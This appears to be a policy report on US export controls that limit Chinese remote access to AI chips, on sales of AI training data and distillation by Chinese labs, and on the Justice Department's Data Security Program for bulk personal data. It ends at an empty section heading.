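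Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed in 2021. The proposal would have given officials more information about who was renting, but it would not by itself have stopped an ordinary Chinese customer from renting. It also would not have covered a Malaysian provider that bought its own chips and resold no American service.

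Congress has considered a more direct remedy in the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would bring remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its main powers. The official summary, in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under American jurisdiction. Foreign users would need a BIS licence to reach controlled items through the cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

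The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill there in August. The bill seems unlikely to become law this year, because it is not one of the three export-control measures in the House's final defence bill.

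Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a milder bill in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Providers that depend on revenue from suspicious customers would have little reason to report them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included customer screening in its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips for China. An exporter must obtain the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, its checks on who its customers are and who owns them, and give BIS a description. Military users and blacklisted organisations may not have remote access to the chips. BIS also requires assurance that barred parties won't get remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also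 verify that the recipient won't pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

These conditions go further than the 2024 proposal because they cover the finished model as well as the customer. But they bind only companies that apply to send chips to China or Macau, so a Chinese company renting better chips in Malaysia faced none of them. The trade they cover has also been small so far. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

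In early March 2026, according to KEI, the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have required a licence for nearly every AI chip export worldwide. It withdrew the draft on 13 March. BIS issued a narrower control in November that also applies worldwide, but only to chips for data centres with certain customers.

### The November 2026 control

BIS's governing statute lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. The new control, section 744.24 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore applies the licence requirement to the chips, based on who will use them remotely. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' scores) to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, or in Macau.

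The US curbs depend on where the customer has its headquarters, so the data centre can be in any country. Johnson incorrectly described the affected data centres as being in embargoed countries. Stan (2026) gives the correct reading in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 4,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Singapore company that belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing. The rule counts that company as Chinese because of where the group is headquartered. The 500 chips add up to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the operator later rents the same customer another 400, the total rises to about 14.2 million, and the control applies.

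The operator can't avoid this by putting the extra 400 chips in a second building and linking it to the first. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold covers "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

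A licence may be needed even though the chips reached Malaysia lawfully, before the Beijing group became a customer. A change of use after the original export can itself require one, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the sale. BIS can thus apply the rule when a data centre's customers change, even if no hardware moves.

The supplier's duty depends on its "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. In American export law, this includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker that sells to an operator with mostly Chinese customers can't protect itself by declining to ask about them. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may not have broken this rule.

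Foreign-made products can normally fall outside American export rules if controlled American content makes up only a small share of their value, usually no more than 25 percent. Section 744.24 sets no minimum share, so a company that builds covered American chips into a foreign server and knows of the restricted use needs a licence to pass the server on, however small the chips' share of its value.

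Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator that sells nothing from the United States, getting no more American chips may be a more serious threat than a fine. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, so some operators may dispute the legality of their past rentals while applying to continue.

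The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Chinese retailers and video platforms can therefore keep renting foreign computing power for a large part of their ordinary business. The exemption also gives a company a reason to describe a mixed cluster as a recommender system.

Chips inside the United States probably fall outside the control. An American data centre operator that installs American chips in Virginia hasn't exported anything, even if its tenant is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a response to data centres in third countries. The Remote Access Security Act could cover the Virginia rental because it would regulate the access itself.

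### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

At the H100's score of 15,800, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Reaching the same total takes about 2,400 of Nvidia's old A100s but only about 330 of its newer B200s. Because the rule counts performance, the number of chips a customer can rent without a licence falls as chips get faster.

A cluster of 760 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. Training runs never reach that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the peak, a reasonable rate for a well-run job, the cluster would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day and 9.5 × 10²⁴ a year. The table shows how long it would need for some well-known training runs. The times for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from the chip-hours their developers reported.

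| Training run | Size | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10²³ operations | Under 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million H800-hours | About 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations (estimate) | About 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 31 million H100-hours | About 4.6 years |
| A run at the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10²⁶ operations | Over 10 years |

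A cluster at the threshold is thus far too small to compete in training today's largest models. But it could train DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, in about five months. It could also adapt an existing model to a new purpose or test ideas for a larger training run elsewhere. If one copy of an advanced model needs a few dozen chips, the cluster could run about twenty copies at once. The threshold is fixed, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result.

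TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not its total use. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for two years without crossing the threshold and perform almost as many operations as it took to train GPT-4. A company that rented 7,500 for a month would do less than half as much computing, but its provider's supplier would need a licence. Under Kim's compute quota, the long rental would count as the larger one. BIS's measure is easier to apply before the work starts, when a supplier has to decide whether to ask for a licence.

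### The provider as gatekeeper

Officials in Washington can't watch every customer of every foreign data centre, so they have passed much of that work to companies. According to Johnson, the rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect ownership. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described the arrangement as a kind of exchange, in which data centres help maintain American security rules in return for access to controlled technology.

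Cloud providers must know how many chips each customer is using to bill them, and they can cut a customer off within minutes. It is harder for them to judge what the chips are doing, because they usually promise not to look at customers' data and many customers encrypt it.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company said its privacy commitments had kept it from seeing what the unit stored. It reviewed its own business records instead, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft could enforce its terms quickly once it knew of the problem, but it had needed journalists to find it.

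Section 744.24 mostly avoids the obvious objection to making providers gatekeepers, which is that they would have to spy on their clients. It depends on the customer's ownership and the amount of computing power, neither of which requires a provider to read anyone's files. The recommender exemption is harder to enforce because the provider has to know what the customer is running. The January 2026 conditions on weights raise the same difficulty.

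Kim would go further and have providers automatically check each user's identity, permissions and circumstances at every point of access, an approach known as "zero trust". Kim would reserve the strictest checks for sensitive work such as military models and give allied researchers more freedom. But a system that sorts log-ins by nationality and project would collect a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong.

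Ownership checks also have limits. A Chinese group can place a nominee or several layers of holding companies between itself and the tenant, and a provider with empty racks has a financial reason to accept the paperwork. Outsiders may struggle even to establish who supplied what to whom. Tanner, in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*, reported that the Malaysian company YTL Power International denied a press report that its data-centre business had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

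Washington is therefore pressing governments as well as companies. Stan reported that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting. Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" companies using ties to the country to get round other states' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They were also consulting local companies about the cost. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion, and asks how the government will show that the new approach helps it track the technology better.

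### Splitting orders and switching suppliers

A customer that wants 3,000 chips could try to rent 600 from each of five unrelated providers in five countries. The rule counts linked data centres together and traces subsidiaries to their parent company, but competing providers don't share customer lists. Each provider could honestly conclude that it was below the threshold.

Large training runs are hard to split between sites because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, and connections between distant data centres are far slower than those inside one. If the customer linked the five sites well enough to work as one cluster, the sites might also meet the definition of linked data centres. This barrier is weakening, however, because researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication between sites. It never applied to inference, the generation of training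 data or small experiments, which a company can divide among many providers with little loss.

It is also unclear whether BIS will count customers at the same data centre together or separately. Morrison Foerster says the threshold covers computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley says it covers what the centre provides to "an entity". If BIS counts all Chinese customers together, ten unrelated start-ups with 80 H100s each would push a data centre over the limit. If it counts them separately, the same centre could serve hundreds of them without a licence. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on this part of the rule before the January deadline. A lower threshold or a shared register of large customers would make splitting harder, but it would also cover many more harmless users.

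The other way to avoid the control is to stop using American technology. A trade association whose members include Nvidia and Google told Congress in September 2026 that "merely creating the impression" of growing government control over American technology does harm, because foreign buyers will come to distrust that technology. The letter was about a bill on tracking chips, and its signatories sell the products in question. But the argument applies at least as well to section 744.24, under which a foreign data centre may need American permission to take on a new customer.

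For now, data centre operators that want large numbers of advanced chips have few alternatives to American designs. Most would presumably give up some Chinese business before they gave up Nvidia chips. But an operator whose customers are nearly all Chinese could equip its next building with Huawei chips and rent them to Chinese companies without seeking US approval. BIS's 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips makes this legally risky, but the risk matters much less to an operator that no longer needs American supplies.

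## Can training data be controlled like a military or dual-use good?

A Chinese company with enough chips, owned or rented, still needs training data. American export law allows it to buy most of that data, and several American firms sell it.

### What developers buy

AI developers used to get most of their text free by copying web pages. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites Epoch AI's estimate that at current rates developers will use up the entire stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The web also lacks much of what they now need. It has plenty of finished contracts and computer programs, but few records of how lawyers and programmers produced them, and few expert judgements of the results. Copying web pages also gives no developer an advantage, since every developer can copy the same ones.

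Developers pay specialist firms to make training data. The data includes problems written by experts, such as a tax question with the right answer and the working, and graded answers. A doctor, for example, marks a model's replies to a patient's question against a list of points that a good reply must cover. Earlier chatbots learned largely from people picking the reply they preferred, which *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature on the industry, calls "a crude signal".

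The newest product is the simulated work environment. The Information describes firms building imitations of office programs such as Salesforce and Excel to train models. A model might be asked to find the unpaid invoices in a spreadsheet and draft a reminder to each customer. It makes many attempts, a checking program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring steps more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, does not require anyone to write out the correct steps.

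Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells all these products, has published a measurement of their effect. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train a version of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. On 480 separate tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. That is a big improvement from a small dataset, but the figure comes from the seller, and the gain may be smaller on work less like the training tasks.

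Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data. Most of the money pays for skilled labour. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from model developers, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to lawyers, doctors and other experts, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor was also offering up to several hundred thousand dollars for records of real work, including the code, chat logs and e-mail of start-ups that had failed or been sold, according to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

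### The dispute over sales to Chinese labs

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure is rough. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, traces it to two data entrepreneurs who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The average is about $83 million per lab, a twelfth of Hovde's figure for a leading developer.

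The newsletter also reports that the data firm AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Mercor says its revenue is running at $2 billion a year (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*), and 2 percent of that is $40 million. On these figures, the two firms account for less than a fifth of the $500 million, so either other firms sell a great deal or the estimate is too high.

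King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, quoted the Republican congressman Michael McCaul as saying that firms wanting American government contracts should not help companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, went further, arguing that policymakers could use existing law to stop data sales to Chinese labs. Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the American frontier, had alarmed officials in Washington that summer. Dagher pointed out that such models need data as well as chips, but policymakers had concentrated on the chips.

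Existing law gives officials some control over training data. BIS can write to a company and require a licence for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Its blacklist covers unpublished software and technology as well as hardware. BIS added the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to that list in January 2025, so an American firm probably already needs a licence to send it an unpublished work environment. Selling the same environment to an unlisted lab usually wouldn't require one. Grading is harder to control because an expert who marks a Chinese model's answers may send only opinions abroad.

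Evidence of what American firms sold to China is patchy. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers an October report warning that the sales endangered national security and America's technological lead. EconoTimes reports that in November ChinaTalk named nine data firms in connection with work for Chinese labs. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for training models in software engineering, but its evidence varied from firm to firm and did not show that all nine sold environments. The research company SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and to Z.ai, and that these did much to improve both labs' models. No public evidence establishes what Surge delivered or under what licence, if any.

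On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China included findings on American data sales. Two weeks later, Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, sided with the committees. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) wrote that Scale has long refused to sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, that it has lost revenue as a result, and that it thinks every supplier to the American military should also refuse.

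Scale has a commercial interest in that standard because it sells to the Pentagon, and Fenkell's post promotes that business. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly stopped using Scale after Meta invested $14 billion in it, which helped Mercor and Surge grow, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. If military buyers excluded firms with Chinese customers, Scale would face less competition for their contracts. Its argument could still be right, but its refusal to sell is weak evidence that the sales are dangerous.

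Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has confirmed that the company has Chinese customers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that he said they bring in less than 1 percent of revenue and rejected the charge that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He doesn't seem to be retreating from the market, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in late November that Mercor plans an Asian office, partly to win more Chinese developers.

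Chinese commentators object to the pressure. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) called it a sign of American insecurity, and 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) complained that politicians were extending the chip restrictions to data and talent. A more practical objection is that China may not need the sellers much. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited several Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found that they preferred to build their own reinforcement-learning data, according to bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026).

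Foody's 1 percent measures how much China matters to Mercor's business, but the security argument depends on how useful the data is to China. If a couple of thousand tasks can raise a model's success rate by 11 points, a contract that is trivial for Mercor could be valuable to Alibaba. Lambert's observation suggests that Alibaba could eventually make similar tasks itself, though a lab might still pay to have them sooner.

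### How control lists treat data

Kolja Brockmann (2026), writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that existing international control lists can cover AI training data and models as "software" or "technology". This is usually because the data or model is connected with another listed item, such as a missile or a radar.

Software is controlled if it is on a control list, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Some states interpret this phrase more strictly than others.

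In export controls, "technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae or technical help. Brockmann thinks this definition could conceivably include training data and finished models. But controls apply only if the information is "required" for a listed item to reach or exceed the performance that put it on the list. Information that is merely useful for designing a missile, for example, isn't controlled.

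Information in the public domain, basic scientific research and software that anyone can buy in a shop are generally exempt.

Catch-all controls, which depend on an item's intended use rather than whether it appears on a control list, apply to exports meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. They also apply to exports for military use in countries under a UN arms embargo, which do not include China. American law goes further and requires a licence for almost any American item meant for Chinese military intelligence.

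### Tank images and coding problems

A company might want to sell a foreign buyer 20,000 radar images of tanks, each labelled with the type of tank and the angle of view. Its export lawyer would first look for an item on an export control list that the images help to make. An obvious one is the guidance system of a missile that recognises its own targets.

The lawyer would then ask whether the images are "required" for that system's performance. They probably are, since the software learns from the labels to tell one tank from another, and that ability makes the missile worth controlling. The company could reply that simulated images would work nearly as well. But someone chose the vehicles, angles and labels for target recognition, and Brockmann suggests treating that kind of intent as evidence. Arms makers often build or commission such datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

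The company could avoid the control if it had already published the images. In the 1990s the American military released MSTAR, a dataset of radar images of vehicles, including the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, and researchers around the world still use it. MSTAR needs no licence, but a private dataset with newer tanks and better radar could need one.

List-based controls would not cover a set of 2,000 general coding problems with automatic tests, because the problems aren't specially designed or required for any listed item. A model trained on them might help to write missile software, but it would help just as much with a payroll system. The catch-all controls would apply only if the seller knew of a forbidden use, and a buyer such as Alibaba can truthfully say that it wants a better coding assistant.

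The answer could depend on what subjects the problems cover. Tencent reportedly sought cybersecurity data, among other data. Tasks that teach a model to break into computers might come close to falling under the existing international control on technology for developing "intrusion software". ChinaTalk raised the dual-use risks of cybersecurity and biology environments, but did not establish that any of the reported sales included such environments.

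The same tests apply to finished models. A program trained to recognise tanks for a missile is specially designed software, so it needs a licence. A general chatbot is not specially designed software in this sense, and it would be exempt anyway if its developer had published the weights. The Diffusion Rule would have covered some unpublished general models, but BIS never enforced it.

The lists can therefore cover narrow military datasets, but they leave out nearly all of the trade that McCaul and Dagher want to stop. Brockmann wants governments to publish clearer guidance, list a few sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and widen the military end-use controls. None of these changes would cover ordinary coding tasks. Washington would have to control those sales based on the buyer, as it does with its blacklist.

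### Personal data inside general models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) offer a different reason to control data. They argue that debates about AI and weapons focus on whether models could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and neglect armies' existing use of AI to conduct surveillance and select targets.

General-purpose models are trained on enormous amounts of personal information, which developers copy from the web or buy from data brokers. This information can also be used to find and track people, and anyone with access to a model trained on it, including a hostile army, may be able to draw on it. Researchers have recovered pieces of training data by questioning models, and nobody has a reliable way to remove such data from a trained model. Limits on computing power don't solve this problem, because even a model trained with little computation can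 contain personal data.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that restrictions on personal data should also cover the models trained on it. The United States already restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China and some other countries, but those rules apply to the records, not to models trained on them. Khlaaf and colleagues also propose keeping all personal data out of the training of commercial models, and possibly separating military models from commercial ones.

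The evidence is strongest on leakage and weaker on targeting. The paper's main examples of targeting are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel has used in Gaza. They rely on personal data, but the paper acknowledges that none of them is a general model. An army that wants to track people would learn far more from a data broker's location records than from fragments it could extract from a chatbot. The danger seems more serious when a general model is combined with other tools. In one case the paper cites, someone linked smart glasses to a face-recognition service and used a model to work out strangers' names and jobs from the results.

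Khlaaf and colleagues accept that if outsiders can extract training data by questioning a model, requiring an export licence for weights or datasets won't keep the data from them. Their argument therefore supports limits on what developers may train on more than it supports export controls.

### What a data control could stop

A dataset is much easier to move than a rack of servers. In March 2026 attackers breached Mercor through a compromised software package and may have exposed up to four terabytes of its internal data, an amount that fits on a portable drive. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that such breaches are reducing the American advantage in specialised data. Export licences do not prevent theft, and a lawful buyer can copy the data it has bought.

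Officials would also struggle to detect the transfers. Software and data almost always travel over a network, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics afterwards. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters. A university group that shares a labelled dataset with a colleague abroad may never have spoken to an export lawyer. He thinks that trying to control all widely useful training data would seriously disrupt both research and trade, which seems excessive for datasets that mostly have harmless uses.

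It is more realistic to control the companies that sell training data than the files themselves. A data firm has contracts, invoices and hundreds or thousands of paid experts, and its customers need a steady supply of new tasks because tasks stop being useful once a model can solve them. A ban on American sales to named labs could cut off future deliveries, though it wouldn't recover data already delivered. Hovde more modestly proposes that BIS monitor the data companies, including foreign investment in them, to learn where valuable data is going.

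If the United States banned sales of training data to China, Chinese labs could buy it elsewhere. The Australian company Appen, one of the oldest in the business, increasingly works for Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo. Investors in China are also trying to set up cheaper local suppliers. The work mainly requires educated people, and China has many of them. A ban would probably slow Chinese labs somewhat in fields where the best experts are in the West, and less in mathematics or programming.

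One argument for selling, made by Jamison (2026) in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, is that America has led in technology by making its products indispensable abroad. That works better for chips, whose buyers come to rely on the maker's software, than for training data. Once a lab has trained on a set of tasks, it keeps the benefit without depending on the seller.

### Distillation

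Instead of buying training data, a developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This requires no transfer of chips, and a regulator has no existing dataset to license, because the customer creates the data by asking the model questions. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing that made the answers good. Under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services, merely using the model is not an export either.

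American labs say that Chinese companies are extracting their models' abilities in a large and organised way. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that companies including DeepSeek were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee. Anthropic reported the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

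Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text for AI training. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main training run, but it could supply data for the later stages, where a small number of good examples can make a large difference. A strong model can also grade another model's answers. Both uses replace work that a lab would otherwise buy from a firm like Mercor.

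In September three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of the practice. Easy Mandarin News' *U.S. Says Six Chinese AI Companies Learned Extensively from U.S. Models* (2026) summarised the charge as sending millions of requests through fake accounts and relay services. China's foreign ministry denied it. Outsiders can't easily check the numbers, because the agencies have not released their full records and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse.

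It is even harder to say how much the copying achieved. Just Security cites a Brookings observation that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American models with far less computing power. The House committees go further and attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. The number of requests isn't enough to judge between these views, because the answer also depends on what a lab did with the responses and how good its model would have been without them.

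Legislators can't sensibly ban distillation itself, because developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling someone else's model usually breaks the owner's terms of service but isn't necessarily illegal. The House report therefore recommends penalties for "illicit extraction". Most of the enforcement falls to the labs, which can check customers' identities, limit how much each account can ask, and look for many accounts sending similar questions. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in late November that the labs were clamping down aggressively. Stricter checks inconvenience honest customers, since a company testing a model before buying it may also send thousands of similar questions. The checks don't apply to models with published weights, which a developer can run on its own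 machines and question as often as it likes.

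## How do states restrict cross-border data flows on security grounds?

Since April 2025, the US Department of Justice's Data Security Program has generally barred American companies from selling Chinese buyers data on the movements of 2,000 Americans' phones. American companies can usually still sell a Chinese lab a set of coding problems. China and the European Union also restrict data transfers, but to protect different things.

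### Why officials fear foreign buyers

Much of the concern is about location data. Many phone apps send a user's position to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell these records. In 2024 the magazine WIRED bought such a dataset from an American broker and used it to follow people in and out of military sites in Germany. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule that created the program, recounts the journalists' findings. Inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons, they counted 38,474 location signals from up to 189 devices. They could also map the entrances and trace some people's routines off the base.

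Records that include names are also cheap. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes an experiment in which Duke University researchers posed as foreign buyers and bought details of nearly 30,000 American service members, including home addresses, health conditions and finances, for 12 to 32 cents a record. At those prices, all the records would have cost less than $10,000. Removing names would do little to anonymize location data, because a phone that is at one house every night and at the Pentagon every day can be linked to its owner.

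In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress of "multiple threat reports" that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. A letter led by Senator Ron Wyden called this the first such confirmation from an active war zone. The command offered no specifics, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026), so Licata goes too far in treating it as established that Iran tracked American troops this way. But the military has since turned off advertising trackers on its devices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*.

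A foreign intelligence service could search health and financial records for an official with large debts or a concealed illness, then blackmail that person for secrets. Licata adds that genetic data can help identify intelligence officers and their relatives, and could support work on biological weapons.

The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page also lists AI development as a danger. A rival could train systems on Americans' records to choose targets for recruitment or propaganda, and the US National Intelligence Council warned in 2020 that China would be able to automate such targeting abroad. The public evidence for this is mostly official assessments and is thinner than the evidence for tracking, which journalists and academics have shown to work by buying the data. Personal records also don't seem to be what Chinese labs most want for general models, since they pay for tasks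 written by experts.

### The American program

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program took effect on 8 April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The department describes its rules as "effectively export controls". They apply to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* still listed the same six in July 2026.

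The rules also apply to "covered persons", mainly companies based in one of the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and people who live there or work for them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California counts as American, so it can collect Americans' data itself, but the program regulates what it passes to its parent. By contrast, BIS's licence requirement for chips has, since November 2023, depended on where a subsidiary's parent is headquartered.

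Most of the restrictions start only when a company deals in data in bulk. The department's fact sheet, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, gives these thresholds, counted over the preceding 12 months:

| Data about Americans | Restrictions apply above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data on a person's molecular biology (epigenomic, proteomic or transcriptomic) | 1,000 people |
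| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise geolocation | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain personal identifiers, such as names linked to social security numbers | 100,000 people |

A dataset that mixes categories is subject to the lowest threshold among them. For example, a file with the medical histories of 1,500 people is below the limit, but adding their photographs puts it over. Records still count if they are encrypted or have the names removed.

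The program covers two kinds of data in any quantity: precise locations inside listed government areas, and sensitive data that a seller markets as concerning current or recent government staff, including soldiers. The Duke researchers bought data from brokers that advertised lists of such staff.

The program bans two types of deal outright. American companies may not sell or license bulk data to covered persons (the rule calls this data brokerage), and they may not give covered persons access to bulk genomic and similar data or to the biological samples it comes from.

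Three other types of transaction, namely supplier contracts, employment, and investments that are more than passive, are "restricted", meaning they are allowed on conditions. An American hospital, for example, may hire a Chinese company to maintain the computers that hold its patients' records if the hospital follows security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These include access controls, encryption, and masking or minimising the data, so that the contractor can do the job without reading the files. If the hospital substitutes its own precautions, the contract is prohibited.

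The rule has extensive exemptions for ordinary business. Banks can process payments, phone companies can arrange roaming, and multinationals can run their payroll. Drug makers may send patient data with the names removed to a Chinese regulator to get a medicine approved. The rule also doesn't cover data that is already lawfully public through government records or widely distributed media, which probably includes much of the web text in AI training sets.

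Indirect sales are harder to stop. When a broker sells bulk data to a French buyer, the contract must forbid resale to covered persons, and the broker must report any breach within 14 days of learning of it. The rule is less strict about storage contracts. In one of its examples, an American DNA-testing company keeps its customers' genetic data with a foreign cloud provider, which then hires people living in a country of concern to manage the database. The rule allows this unless the American company set it up to evade the law. That looks like a serious gap, since staff in China could work with genetic data that no Chinese company may buy.

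Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Data Security Program Task Force Update* puts the maximum civil penalty for violating the program at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators risk a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### A chatbot that counts as a data sale

The Department of Justice uses an example to show how the ban on data brokerage applies to AI. A US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern builds a chatbot and trains it on bulk health data, meaning the records of more than 10,000 Americans. The chatbot can reproduce those records in its answers, although that is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including one to its parent company.

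The ban applies to the subsidiary because it is an American company, and the parent is a covered person. Using a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, but this subsidiary knows or should know that subscribers can obtain the records by asking the chatbot for them. The subscribers did not collect the records directly from the patients, so the subscription transfers data from a provider to an outside recipient, which is data brokerage. The sale to the parent is therefore illegal, even though the contract mentions only a chatbot.

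Because data brokerage is banned rather than restricted, encryption and access controls would not make the sale legal. The subsidiary would have to either prevent the model from outputting the records or refuse to sell to covered persons.

In the example, a law about records covers some models, but only because those models can reproduce the records. A model that had learned from the same files to predict heart disease, but could not reproduce them, could apparently be sent to China legally, even though it might retain much of the data's value. The program therefore addresses the worry about spying on individuals much better than the worry about AI trained on data about a rival's population.

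"Capable of reproducing" is also a hard test to apply, because a skilled user may be able to extract a great deal from a model that an ordinary user would get nothing from. The safest course for a company with customers in China is to keep bulk health records out of the training data.

### Enforcement so far

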